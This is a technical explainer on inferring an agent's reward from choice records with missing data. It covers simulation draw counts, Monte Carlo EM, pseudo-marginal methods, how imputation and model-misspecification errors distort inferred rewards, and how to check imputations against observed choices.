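| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0027 | 0.0004 | 6.3 | Almost 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.63 | 90% |

With N = 10,000 trips, 100 draws per trip equals √N, and the bias is large enough to make the interval unreliable. Using 1,000 draws per trip nearly eliminates the problem. If the observer later collects a million trips but still uses 100 draws per trip, the interval becomes very narrow and almost always misses the true value.

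The rule describes how R should grow but doesn't give a starting value. In *Simulation error in maximum likelihood estimation of discrete choice models*, Czajkowski and Budzinski (2019) simulated data for 400 to 1,200 people, each making 4 to 12 choices. Although the square root of 1,200 is about 35, the desired precision took more than 2,000 draws in some settings with five product attributes and more than 20,000 in some with ten. These were Sobol draws, which cover the range of possibilities more evenly than ordinary random numbers and performed best of the four types compared.

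The rule also does not cover every simulation an observer might run. Zhu (2026), in *Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, studies people who decide how much costly information to gather before they choose. The observer simulates both the likelihood and the expectations behind each person's decision. Lee's rates apply to the likelihood draws, but errors in the simulated expectations affect the likelihood through the solution to the person's decision problem, which makes their effect harder to analyse. Zhu therefore assumes that the resulting error in the slope of the average log-likelihood shrinks faster than 1/√N. An observer who estimates the values in the Boltzmann formula by simulating possible futures faces a similar difficulty and should test the number of those simulations separately.

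### Moments and shared draws

Taking logs causes the bias, so one way to avoid it is to estimate the reward without them. The method of simulated moments compares averages in the record, such as the number of left turns per trip, with the same averages in simulated data. Simulation errors then enter the comparison directly and cancel across records, provided each record has its own draws. A fixed R is enough, and Armstrong, Gallant and colleagues (2015), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of Estimators with Overlapping Simulation Draws*, put the loss of efficiency at order 1/R. In the airport example, if we match the share of trips that end in the suburbs, simulation multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/R, so ten draws per trip would raise the standard error by about 5%, regardless of the number of trips.

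The drawback is that the observer must choose which averages to match, and a poor choice discards evidence that the likelihood would use. Armstrong and colleagues note that even when the model is wrong, maximum likelihood also has a clear meaning, because it still minimizes a well-defined distance between the model and the data. This is one reason simulated likelihood remains popular.

Another option is to keep the likelihood but use the same R draws for every record. The estimate then approaches a normal distribution as N and R both increase, whatever their relative rates. The log still causes a bias of order 1/R, but the shared draws add a larger random error of order 1/√R. An interval that allows for this random error is therefore valid, although it may be wide.

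Sung and Geyer (2007), in *Monte Carlo likelihood inference for missing data models*, give the variance for this case. For a single parameter and with R shared draws it has the form

a/N + b/R,

where a/N is the usual sampling variance and b depends on how the observer simulates the missing data. The observer can estimate both parts from a single run. If a and b are equal and N is 10,000, then 100 shared draws make the standard error ten times as large as it would be with an exact likelihood. With 10,000 shared draws it is 41% larger, and with 100,000 it is 5% larger. Miasojedow, Niemiro and Rejchel (2018), in *Asymptotics of maximum likelihood estimators based on Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, prove that a likelihood approximated with draws from a Markov chain also yields a normally distributed estimate as both sample sizes grow.

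Sung and Geyer recommend sharing draws, while Armstrong and colleagues consider separate draws more accurate where they are feasible. They assume different limits on computation. If the total number of random draws is fixed, reusing every draw for every record is better than dividing the draws among records. But each reuse requires another calculation, and if the number of calculations is fixed, separate draws give less random error. Sharing makes most sense when generating a draw takes more computing time than the calculation that uses it.

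One of Sung and Geyer's tests used only ten people, each with 15 yes-or-no responses. With 10,000 shared draws, the estimates of two parameters were 6.15 and 1.31, compared with 6.13 and 1.33 from the exact likelihood. The true values were 5 and 0.71. The simulation error was about 0.02, while the sampling errors were 1.13 and 0.62, so more draws would have done little to bring the estimates closer to the true values.

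Shared draws work well when the missing item is a trait such as a person's general taste for risk, because the same simulated taste can be tried on every record. They work less well for missing routes because, for example, a simulated path from the airport to the suburbs is useless for a taxi that disappeared in the centre.

### Monte Carlo EM

Monte Carlo EM replaces the exact weights of EM with random completions, and draws new ones in each round.

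If the observer in the 100-choice example makes the same number of draws per gap in every round, the estimated share of A keeps varying around 0.7 indefinitely. Its standard deviation is 0.032 with one draw per gap, 0.010 with ten and 0.003 with a hundred, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

Neath (2012), in *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, reviews what researchers have proved about this. With a fixed but large number of draws and a suitable starting point, the estimate will very probably come close to a maximum of the likelihood at some point. The observer has no way of telling when. To converge in the usual sense, the number of draws must increase from round to round. For one broad class of models, Fort and Moulines proved in 2003 that a version of the algorithm converges if the sum

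1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + 1/R₃ + …

is finite, where R_t is the number of draws in round t. This holds if R_t grows in proportion to t², but not if it grows in proportion to t. Neath adds that weaker conditions are often enough.

The observer can start with few draws because the early steps are large. In the 100-choice example, the first round moves the estimate by 0.12 from a starting share of 0.5. With ten draws per gap, the random error in that step is about 0.01. By the fourth round, the step is 0.008, smaller than the random error of 0.009. Each step is 0.4 times as long as the one before, so keeping the error in proportion to the step would require 6.25 times as many draws in each round as in the previous one.

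*A review of Monte Carlo-based versions of the EM algorithm* (Ruth, 2024) describes several rules that adjust the number of draws automatically. Booth and Hobert calculate a confidence interval for the estimate that exact EM would have produced in that round. If the interval includes the previous estimate, random error may account for the whole change, so they increase the number of draws for the next round by a third, a quarter or a fifth. They stop when the relative change in the estimate has stayed below a small threshold, such as 0.002, for three rounds in a row, because a single small change can occur by chance.

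The ascent-based rule of Caffo, Jank and Jones is designed to preserve EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls. After each step, the observer calculates a lower confidence limit for the improvement in the function that EM maximizes. If the limit is above zero, the likelihood has very probably risen, and the observer accepts the step. If not, the observer adds draws in the same round, for example half as many again, and recalculates the step until the limit is positive. The next round starts with at least as many draws as the previous round ended with. The algorithm stops when an upper confidence limit for the improvement falls below a tolerance such as 0.001.

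Stochastic approximation manages with few draws per round because it keeps the earlier ones. The observer updates a running average of the completed record,

new average = (1 − α_k) × old average + α_k × latest draws,

and re-estimates the reward from it. The weight α_k shrinks with the round number k, so random errors have less and less effect. Choosing the weights takes some care. They must add up to infinity, or the estimate could stop before reaching the maximum, while their squares must have a finite sum, or the noise would persist. With weights of 1/k, draws from the first round still count for 2% of the average after 50 rounds, although they came from a poor early estimate. With weights of 1/k^0.7, they count for less than 0.1%.

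Ruth compared the methods on the blood types of 34 people, where the missing items were the genes behind each type. The exact estimates for the frequencies of two genes were 0.299 and 0.128, with standard errors of 0.062 and 0.042.

| Method | Draws | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo EM, adjusted by hand | 50 rounds of 100, then 20 of 1,000 | 0.298 and 0.128 |
| Ascent-based rule | Starting at 10 and rising | 0.299 and 0.127 |
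| Stochastic approximation of the slope | 50 rounds of 10 | 0.291 and 0.127 |
| Stochastic approximation of the EM function | 50 rounds of 10 | 0.301 and 0.128 |

Stochastic approximation used 500 draws in total, compared with 25,000 for the version adjusted by hand. Its largest error was 0.008, about an eighth of the standard error. Ruth did not give the methods equal computing time, and warns against drawing general conclusions from such a simple problem.

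### Particles in Bayesian methods

A Bayesian observer wants a range of plausible rewards instead of one estimate. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm produces this range by proposing new rewards and accepting or rejecting each one based on the ratio of its likelihood to that of the current reward. When the likelihood is too hard to calculate, the pseudo-marginal method estimates it from simulated completions of the data, called particles.

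This method avoids the bias Lee found because it uses the estimated likelihood itself, not its log. *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo when using an unbiased likelihood* (2012) points out that any fixed number of particles leaves the target distribution unchanged. With too few particles, however, the algorithm becomes very slow. If the estimated likelihood of one reward happens to be far too high, the algorithm rejects nearly every alternative and can stay at that reward for a long time. The paper recommends using enough particles to give the estimated log-likelihood a standard deviation between 1.0 and 1.7, with 1.2 as a compromise.

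That standard deviation applies to the whole record, and errors accumulate over its gaps. If every gap resembled the taxi's half-hour gap, keeping the standard deviation at 1.2 would take about 230 particles per gap for 100 gaps and about 23,000 per gap for 10,000 gaps. Because the number of particles per gap must grow in proportion to the number of gaps, the computation for each step grows with the square of the number of gaps. *Large Sample Asymptotics of the Pseudo-Marginal Method* (2018) supports the assumption behind such guidelines by showing that, under weak conditions, the error in the log-likelihood approaches a normal distribution with constant mean and variance.

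Most of this computation is needed because each proposal uses new random numbers. Deligiannidis, Doucet and Pitt (2015), in *The Correlated Pseudo-Marginal Method*, change the random numbers only slightly between the current reward and the proposed one. The two estimates then have similar errors, which largely cancel in the ratio. For models in which each record has its own missing item, their results suggest that the number of particles can grow as slowly as √N. In their tests, the method was 20 to 50 times as efficient as drawing new random numbers for each proposal with a few hundred data points, and more than 100 times as efficient with a few thousand.

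Data augmentation needs only one draw per unobserved choice in each round, but it needs more rounds because each reward it draws resembles the one before. In the 100-choice example, the correlation between successive rewards is about 0.4, so it takes about 2.3 rounds to gain as much information as one independent draw of the reward would give. If 95% of the information were missing, it would take about 39 rounds.

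### Long gaps leave fewer usable draws

These numbers are counts of draws that fit the record. In the taxi log, only 23% of simulated paths fit, so 100 usable completions take about 430 paths. On a road network, a longer gap lets the taxi reach more places, so fewer paths fit. If the taxi is equally likely to end on any of 1,000 road segments, 100 usable completions take about 100,000 paths. Drawing with the backward probabilities avoids this waste because every path then ends at the next recorded state.

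When the record contains noisy readings, few paths are impossible, but some fit much better than others. The observer gives each path a weight w for how well it fits, and the number of usable draws is roughly

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

If one path out of 1,000 carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the 1,000 paths are about as informative as four equally weighted ones. Deligiannidis and colleagues note that the relative variance of such weighted estimates typically grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If each new reading halved the number of usable draws, ten readings would reduce 1,000 draws to about one.

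Particle filters limit this loss. They simulate all the paths together, and at each reading they drop some that fit badly and copy some that fit well. This keeps more good paths, but many of them share the same early steps, so the observer should check how many different paths remain at the start of a long gap.

### Choosing a number and knowing when to stop

The table brings the rules together. N is the number of records and f is the fraction of missing information.

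| Method | Draws per gap or record | Change as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping uninformative gaps, or summing exactly | None | None |
| Multiple imputation, for the estimate alone | 5 to 20 | None |
| Multiple imputation, for a standard error stable to 5% | 1 + 200f² | None |
| Simulated likelihood, separate draws | Often hundreds or thousands | Faster than √N |
| Simulated likelihood, shared draws | One large set for all records | Faster than N, to make simulation noise negligible |
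| Simulated moments, separate draws | About 10 | None |
| Monte Carlo EM | About 10 at first, rising each round | None, for a fixed share of the standard error |
| Stochastic approximation | About 10 per round | None per round |
| Data augmentation | One per round | None per round |
| Pseudo-marginal method | Enough for a standard deviation near 1.2 in the log-likelihood | In proportion to N, or at least √N with correlated draws |

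A fixed number of imputed values is enough when random errors average out across gaps at the same rate as sampling error. The number has to grow with the data when the method takes the log of each simulated probability, reuses one set of errors for every record, or multiplies estimated probabilities over the whole record.

An observer can settle on a number as follows.

1. Drop the gaps that carry no evidence, and sum exactly over the others wherever this is practical.
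2. Set a tolerance before looking at the results, such as a simulation error of at most 10% of the standard error. Von Hippel warns that researchers may otherwise be tempted to impute again and again until they get the result they want.
3. For multiple imputation, run 20 pilot imputations and apply the quadratic rule to the upper limit for f. In the 100-choice example, a pilot estimate of 0.4 has an upper limit of 0.55, and a standard error stable to 5% takes about 62 imputations.
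4. For a simulated likelihood with separate draws, estimate the reward with R draws and again with 2R. The bias is proportional to 1/R, so the change between the two estimates roughly equals the bias that remains. In the airport example with 10,000 trips, doubling from 100 would bring the bias within the tolerance at 800 draws, where it is 8% of the standard error.
5. Repeat the final analysis with new random numbers. If the estimates differ by more than the tolerance, increase the number of draws.
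6. When new records arrive, keep the number of imputations unless f has changed. For a simulated likelihood with separate draws, a record four times as long needs more than twice as many draws per record.

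## Trace how errors in imputed choices reach the reward

A wrong imputation model can distort the inferred reward no matter how many values the observer draws. The size of the distortion depends more on the pattern of the model's errors than on their number.

### Errors in a single choice

Suppose an agent chooses A 70% of the time, and the software that labels its choices gets 10% of them wrong at random. The observer then sees A in

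0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

of the choices, and the estimate of beta times the value difference falls from 0.85 to ln(0.66/0.34), which also happens to be 0.66. If the agent chooses A 95% of the time, the observer sees A in 86% of the choices and the estimate falls from 2.94 to 1.82.

Random errors shrink the estimate because they relabel more choices of the common option than of the rare one. At a 10% error rate, the estimate converges to at most ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, even for an agent who never chooses B. A lower beta would shrink every value difference by the same factor, but these errors shrink the smaller difference by 22% and the larger one by 38%, which also changes the ratio between them. Selective recording instead shifts every estimate by the same amount.

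An observer who knows the error rate can correct for the shrinkage, but the corrected estimate is sensitive to that rate when choices are lopsided. If A makes up 86% of the labels, an error rate of 5% implies a value difference of 2.20, 10% implies 2.94 and 12% implies 3.61. An error rate of 14% would imply that the agent never chose B, which makes the estimate infinite.

Hard imputation errs in only one direction, so it inflates the estimate. In the 100-choice example, suppose the 40 missing choices were really 28 As and 12 Bs. The table compares three ways of filling them in.

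| Labels given to the 40 gaps | Wrong labels, on average | Share of A in the full record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 12 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| The true choice, with 30% flipped at random | 12 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| A random draw, A with probability 0.7 | 17 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Random draws mislabel the most choices, but they are the only method that gives a correct estimate, because about as many As are mislabeled as B as Bs are mislabeled as A. The accuracy of the imputed choices is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the reward.

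Errors in imputed choices affect the reward estimate only through their net effect on the share of A. If they shift that share by a small amount, the estimate shifts by about that amount divided by p(1 − p), where p is the true share. A shift of one percentage point changes the estimate by 0.05 when p is 0.7 and by 0.21 when p is 0.95.

If the observer alternates between imputing and re-estimating, the error also feeds into later rounds. Suppose the imputation model overstates the probability of A in the 40 gaps by 0.05 in each round. Starting from the correct share of 0.7, the first round gives 0.72, the second gives 0.728, and the estimate settles at 0.733. The final error is 1/(1 − m) times the first-round error, where m is the fraction of missing information. That factor is 1.7 when m is 0.4 and 20 when m is 0.95.

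### Errors along a trajectory

In a sequence, a wrong choice can also mislead the observer about where actions lead. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, bound the effect of both problems for an agent that acts optimally. They begin with the feasible set, which contains every reward that would make the agent's policy optimal. All these rewards have the form

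r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a).

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and ζ(s, a) is what the agent would lose by taking action a in state s. ζ(s, a) is zero for actions the agent takes and zero or more for the rest.

Now suppose the observer has only an estimated policy and estimated probabilities P̂ for the consequences of actions. For every reward r in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains a reward r̂ with

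|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ(s, a) × W(s, a) + γ |Σ_{s′} (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)|.

W(s, a) is 1 if the estimated policy sometimes takes action a and the agent never does, and 0 otherwise.

The policy term, ζ × W, does not depend on how often the false action appears. Suppose a driver never turns left at a certain junction because the turn would lower total reward by 3. If a single imputed route includes the turn, the estimated policy includes it too, and every reward in the estimated set must make the turn as good as the driver's usual choice. The policy term is then 3, whether the observer imputed one false left turn or a hundred. Under a Boltzmann model, one left turn in 1,000 trips would count as a rare mistake. An observer who plans to assume exact optimality should therefore not fill gaps with draws from a model that allows mistakes.

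The dynamics term is the error in the expected value of the next state, multiplied by the discount factor. If the observer thinks a street leads to a fast road with probability 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, and the fast road is worth 10 more than the alternative, then a discount factor of 0.99 gives a term of 0.99 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.99. Imputed actions can also cause this error. An observer who learns the dynamics from a completed record will, wherever an imputed action is wrong, attribute the next state to an action that wasn't taken.

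In practice the observer picks a reward from the estimated set and needs to know whether the true set contains one close to it. Here W is 1 when the agent sometimes takes an action that the estimated policy omits. Hard imputation can cause this omission. If drivers split between two equally good streets at a junction where every choice is missing, filling all the gaps with one street removes the other from the estimated policy. To avoid this, the observer has to identify every action the agent takes in each state. In the original direction, identifying one action per state was enough to make the policy term zero. The two requirements are the same for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state.

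The theorem guarantees that a close reward exists, but the observer may not select it. Closeness between the sets is a weak guarantee because both sets contain the reward that is zero everywhere. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a similar analysis for problems with a fixed number of steps.

A reward error matters for later decisions only if it changes what the observer does. If every estimated reward is within ε of the true one, every policy's estimated total is within ε/(1 − γ) of its true total. The best policy under the estimated reward therefore earns at most 2ε/(1 − γ) less than the best policy under the true reward. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the maximum loss is 2. Metelli and colleagues refine this bound by weighting each error by how often an agent would encounter it under these two policies, so a large error in the reward for a back road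 has no effect if neither policy uses that road.

### Errors in hidden states

When the states are hidden, an error at one step can carry over to the next. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, trace such errors through to the reward. Their record contains every action, but the states are hidden and must be imputed. They also use people's preferences between pairs of trajectories, which they assume follow the Boltzmann formula.

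At each step the learner holds a belief, meaning a probability for every possible hidden state. It updates the belief after each action and observation, using a model of the environment that it has estimated and that is slightly wrong. Each update therefore adds some new error, and part of the old error survives. If the surviving part is at most a fraction α on average, the expected belief error after t steps is at most

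(1 + α + α² + … + α^(t−1)) × c = (1 − α^t)/(1 − α) × c,

where c limits the error added at each step. When α is below 1, the multiplier never exceeds 1/(1 − α). That limit is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9. At 1 or above, the theorem gives no guarantee.

The fraction α comes from two overlaps:

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ).

κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two current states under the same action. The overlap is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. When κ_P is high, the next state depends little on the current one, so old errors fade quickly. κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap between the observations that different states produce. In a four-state example in the paper, κ_P is 0.71 and κ_Φ is 0.32, so α is 0.88 and the multiplier is at most about 8.

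The condition is hard to meet. In the taxi log with three districts, κ_P is 0.6, from comparing the airport with the suburbs. Suppose the observer's only evidence is whether the phone mast from the earlier example places the taxi in the centre. Then κ_Φ is 0.3, from comparing the centre with the airport, and α is 1.24, so the theorem gives no guarantee against the errors that a wrong model adds at every step. An older condition by McDonald and Yüksel, (1 − κ_P)(2 − κ_Φ) < 1, applies when the model is correct but the starting belief is wrong. Here the left side is 0.68, so under a correct model a mistake about the taxi's first district fades.

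The guarantee fails on a road network because two distant road segments have no next segment in common, which makes κ_P 0 and α at least 1 whatever the observations. Errors need not explode, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can fail even when the problem is easy. For example, observations that identify the state perfectly make a wrong belief almost impossible, but they also make κ_Φ zero and α as large as possible.

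The belief error then distorts the features of the trajectories that people compared. In simplified form, the bound on the reward error is

√d/(ρ√N) + TBε/(ρ√ζ) + M√ζ.

N is the number of comparisons, d the number of reward weights, T the number of steps in a trajectory and ε the average belief error. B limits the size of the features at each step, and M limits the size of the weights. The proof adds the constant ζ so that its measure of error also works for features the comparisons barely cover.

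More comparisons shrink only the sampling term, √d/(ρ√N). The mismatch term, which contains ε, and the regularization term, M√ζ, remain. With the proof's value of ζ, both are roughly proportional to √ε, so halving them requires reducing the belief error to a quarter of its size. Once the sampling term is small, the observer gains more from a better model of the hidden states than from collecting more comparisons.

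Zolnouri and Cayci tested the links of this chain separately, all on synthetic data. In the first test, they gave the learner an altered model with 20 hidden states and followed its belief for 25 steps. The error rose, then levelled off. It was larger for larger α and roughly proportional to the size of the alteration.

The second test used a form of EM to estimate the model itself. Over 20 rounds, the median error fell to about 0.42 of its starting value, compared with 0.29 for a reference version that approximated having unlimited data. Zolnouri and Cayci kept only five models that had passed checks for good behaviour, with α near 0.5, so the result doesn't show how often EM would work this well.

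The reward test used belief errors generated directly, at levels from 0.05 to 0.30, and between 10 and 50,000 comparisons of 10-step trajectories. The reward error fell as the number of comparisons grew and was generally larger when the belief error was larger, as the theorem predicts. No experiment started with incomplete trajectories and ended with a learned reward. Missing actions would add another source of error, because each belief update depends on the action taken.

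The bound shows how the error scales, not how large it will be. Its weak point is the constant

1/ρ = 2 + exp(2TBM) + exp(−2TBM),

which grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. With B at 0.1 and M at 1, as in the reward test, 1/ρ is about 9.5 for 10 steps, 57 for 20 steps and 22,000 for 50 steps. It equals 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most lopsided comparison the model allows, so the proof treats every comparison as if it were that uninformative. Even in the 10-step test with a belief error of 0.05, the full mismatch and regularization terms add up to about 8, while the limits on the features and weights keep the actual error below about 4.4.

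### Wrong menus

An observer who is wrong about which options were available can infer a reversed preference, even if every recorded choice is correct. Suppose the office worker's vegetarian café was closed on half the days and the observer didn't know. Under the Boltzmann formula, the worker's true values of 2, 1 and 0 would produce 33% café lunches, 49% noodles and 18% doughnuts. The observer would conclude that noodles are worth 0.38 more than the café meal, when they are worth 1 less. The comparison between noodles and doughnuts would still be right, because both were available every day. When imputing a missing lunch on a day the café was open, the observer would give the café a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.67.

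The simulations by Freedman and colleagues show how much the type of menu error matters. They placed a simulated person and a robot in grid environments with lava and a goal, and gave the robot a wrong menu of the routes the person could have shown it. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real menu. Negative regret means the error helped.

| Menu the robot assumed | Menu containing the best option | Mean regret | Robot's typical confidence |
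|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the real menu | Both | 0.04 | Too high |
| The real menu and more | Both | −0.04 | Too low |
| Some real options and some false ones | Both | −0.001 | Too high |
| The real menu and more | Assumed menu only | 0.228 | Too low |
| Some real options and some false ones | Assumed menu only | 2.059 | Varied |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a typical menu error didn't change what the robot did. A few cases of very high regret produced the high mean in the last row, where the worst regret was 24.7. In these cases the person picked the better of two bad routes, and the robot compared that route only with better ones the person couldn't have taken.

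Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that stayed clear of the lava, and its regret was 0.666.

They suggest that an observer who doesn't know the real menu should err towards assuming a large one, because this makes the case in the last row less likely. But assuming too many options can also cause errors, as in the lunch example, where adding the closed café was enough to reverse a preference.

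### Wrong models of the agent

A wrong assumption about an agent's bias harms reward inference more than the bias itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares the two in random decision problems and a driving task. When the observer modeled the bias correctly, it sometimes made the reward easier to infer. Assuming Boltzmann rationality regardless of the actual bias hurt inference far more than the differences between biases did. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

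Whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward is a matter of dispute. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a condition under which it does. Let θ be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the estimate. Then, averaged over datasets,

‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. Here it compares the person's real choice probabilities with those the assumed model gives for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c comes from the strong log-concavity condition, which requires the log-probability of each choice, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere by at least c.

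For a Boltzmann choice between two options with beta at 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), so lopsided choices again give the weakest protection. In large samples, only the assumed model has to have this curvature for the argument to hold, so it also applies to the randomly flipped labels. When the flips make A appear to be chosen 86% of the time instead of 95%, D is 0.059 and c is 0.0475. The bound then allows an error of up to 1.6 in the value difference, and the actual error is 1.1.

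Hong and colleagues also bound D for two common mistakes. If the person misjudges the consequences of actions, D is at most proportional to the size of the misjudgement. The same holds for an error in the discount factor. But the constants can be large. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the observer and 0.8 for the person, the bound on D is 40.

The condition requires that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This can fail in ordinary problems, such as a simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues give.

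Without the condition, a tiny error in the model can make the estimate badly wrong. In their construction, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 1 makes high numbers rewarding, and one near 0 makes low numbers rewarding. An observer who sees the agent pick a single number, say 0.9, and assumes a Boltzmann model will infer that θ is close to 1. But suppose the real agent follows the Boltzmann formula except that, when θ is below 0.001, it is a billion times as likely as the formula predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, the Boltzmann model is almost identical to an accurate model of the agent by the usual measures, yet the agent's choice of 0.9 is actually evidence that θ is near 0.

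Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the departure has to occur exactly at the recorded choice. They found no such collapse in experiments with simulated biases in grid worlds and a moon-landing game. They also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash short of the pad. The reward error fell steadily as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards an imitation of these people. But the observer had to infer only one number in each test, such as the position of the landing pad, so the tests provide little evidence about rewards with many interacting parts.

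Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have, and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the parameters but not the ranking of policies. Negating a reward function whose values are all tiny hardly changes the parameters but reverses the ranking. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

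By this measure, even an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy can make the reward inferred under Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy inaccurate. For example, if a nearly indifferent agent chooses A over B 50.5% of the time, underestimating that share by one percentage point makes the agent appear to prefer B. The measure ignores the scale of rewards, so it counts this reversal as a complete failure, although the agent would lose almost nothing by choosing B. The result is more worrying if the observer later uses the inferred reward where the same preference has larger consequences.

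Their results on the discount factor and the consequences of actions don't depend on near-indifference. Any mistake in either, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and considers a reward that gives 990 for entering a square and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The penalty is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 on entry, so the two cancel and the observer can't rule this reward out from the recorded behaviour. For a person whose discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, so the same reward makes every visit worth 10. Larger amounts can make this discrepancy arbitrarily large. In their work on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate prove that a learned reward may also fail to transfer to a new discount factor, even one very close to the old.

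An observer can rule out this construction by restricting the possible rewards. For example, a model with only four weights, for turns and travelling time, has no separate reward for entering a square. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, but warn that the true reward must also satisfy them.

They also describe exactly which errors in the behaviour model are harmless. Boltzmann inference stays accurate when the agent acts just as a Boltzmann-rational agent would with a reward that ranks policies almost the same way as the true one. A wrong beta is always harmless because it only rescales the reward. Randomly flipped labels generally cause errors because they shrink the inferred differences in reward unevenly, which can change how whole sequences of choices rank.

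### Goals that few choices reveal

A model can predict nearly every choice and still have the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the choices, or all of the recorded ones if day 100 is missing. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100 choices, but a small flaw in how it links the tasks to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%. The advantage of the correct reward shrinks as the plan gets longer, so another error in the model can more easily outweigh it.

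Their simulation of procrastination shows the same weakness. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last. After six days, a model in which she acts optimally apart from random noise gives a very high probability that she cares too little about the task to make the effort. When she finally does it, the model explains the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for time inconsistency never gives a high probability that she doesn't care. If the last day were missing, an observer using the first model would probably fill it in as another day of waiting and keep the wrong conclusion.

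Real records often lack these decisive choices. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet companies follow some users for years but see only what they do online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every day, but not the exam or the internship that the reading led to. Imputing the missing choices from the recorded ones would add more days of reading and make the student appear to value reading for its own sake.

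## Check and correct the result against observed choices

A completed record agrees with the model that filled it in, so any check has to rely on the observed choices. The observer can start by working out what those choices show without assuming anything about the gaps.

### Bounds that assume nothing

In the 100-choice example, the agent took A in 42 of the 60 recorded choices. The share of A across all 100 choices could be anywhere from 0.42, if all 40 missing choices were B, to 0.82, if they were all A. We therefore can't tell from the record alone which option the agent prefers. A longer record with the same proportion of missing choices would leave a range just as wide.

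Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, argues that imputation hides this range by relying on assumptions that few researchers defend. Imputed choices give the right share only if they have the same average as the missing ones. The usual justification is that the data are missing at random, which the record can't confirm. Manski cites the documentation of a US housing survey, in which the Census Bureau says that it copies most missing answers from similar households and doesn't know how close the copies are to the truth. An observer who trusts a distribution for the missing values can use its mean in the estimate, which is more precise than using random draws from it.

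Manski suggests that observers who must report a single number without making assumptions use the midpoint of the range, which is 0.62 here. It can be wrong by at most 0.20, while the usual estimate of 0.70 could be 0.28 too high.

A range from 0.42 to 0.82 doesn't show whether the agent chose A more often than not, so an observer who has to act on the agent's preference may need assumptions to narrow it. Inferring rewards requires assumptions anyway, because even a complete record doesn't reveal them unless the observer assumes some link between values and choices. Manski accepts credible assumptions and wants researchers to report the interval that those assumptions support. If the observer has reason to believe that the agent took A in 50 to 90% of the missing choices, the overall share is between 0.62 and 0.78, so A was the majority choice. Revealed-preference bounds also narrow the range,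 by ruling out some possible choices in particular gaps. The observer should therefore state the assumptions behind an imputation, test those that can be checked against the record, and vary the rest.

### Hide recorded choices and predict them

To test an imputation model, the observer can hide some recorded choices, re-estimate the reward without them, and compare the imputed values with the real ones. The hidden choices should follow the pattern of the real gaps. Suppose every gap in the taxi log covers two entries in a row, but the observer hides single entries. If a driver was at the airport at 12:00 and in the suburbs at 12:20, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the driver being in the centre at 12:10. In the real half-hour gap, no district had a probability above 0.45 at 12:10, so the test would make the imputations look more reliable than they are.

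The share of correct guesses is a poor score. If one model gives A a probability of 0.70 and hard imputation has inflated another model's probability to 0.82, both guess A every time and are right about 70% of the time. Comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies can tell them apart, because when a model gives A a probability of 0.82, A should be chosen about 82% of the time. With 60 hidden choices, the observed share of A has a standard error of 0.06, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.82 is only just detectable.

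A model can also pass this comparison overall but give the wrong probabilities for the gaps. Suppose the agent takes A 90% of the time at rush hour and 50% at other times, and the recorded choices are split equally between the two. A model that ignores the time of day gives A a probability of 70%, which matches its overall frequency in the record. But if 30 of the 40 gaps fall at rush hour, the correct average probability for the gaps is 80%. The observer should therefore compare probabilities with frequencies separately for each group of choices that is more common among the gaps than in the record.

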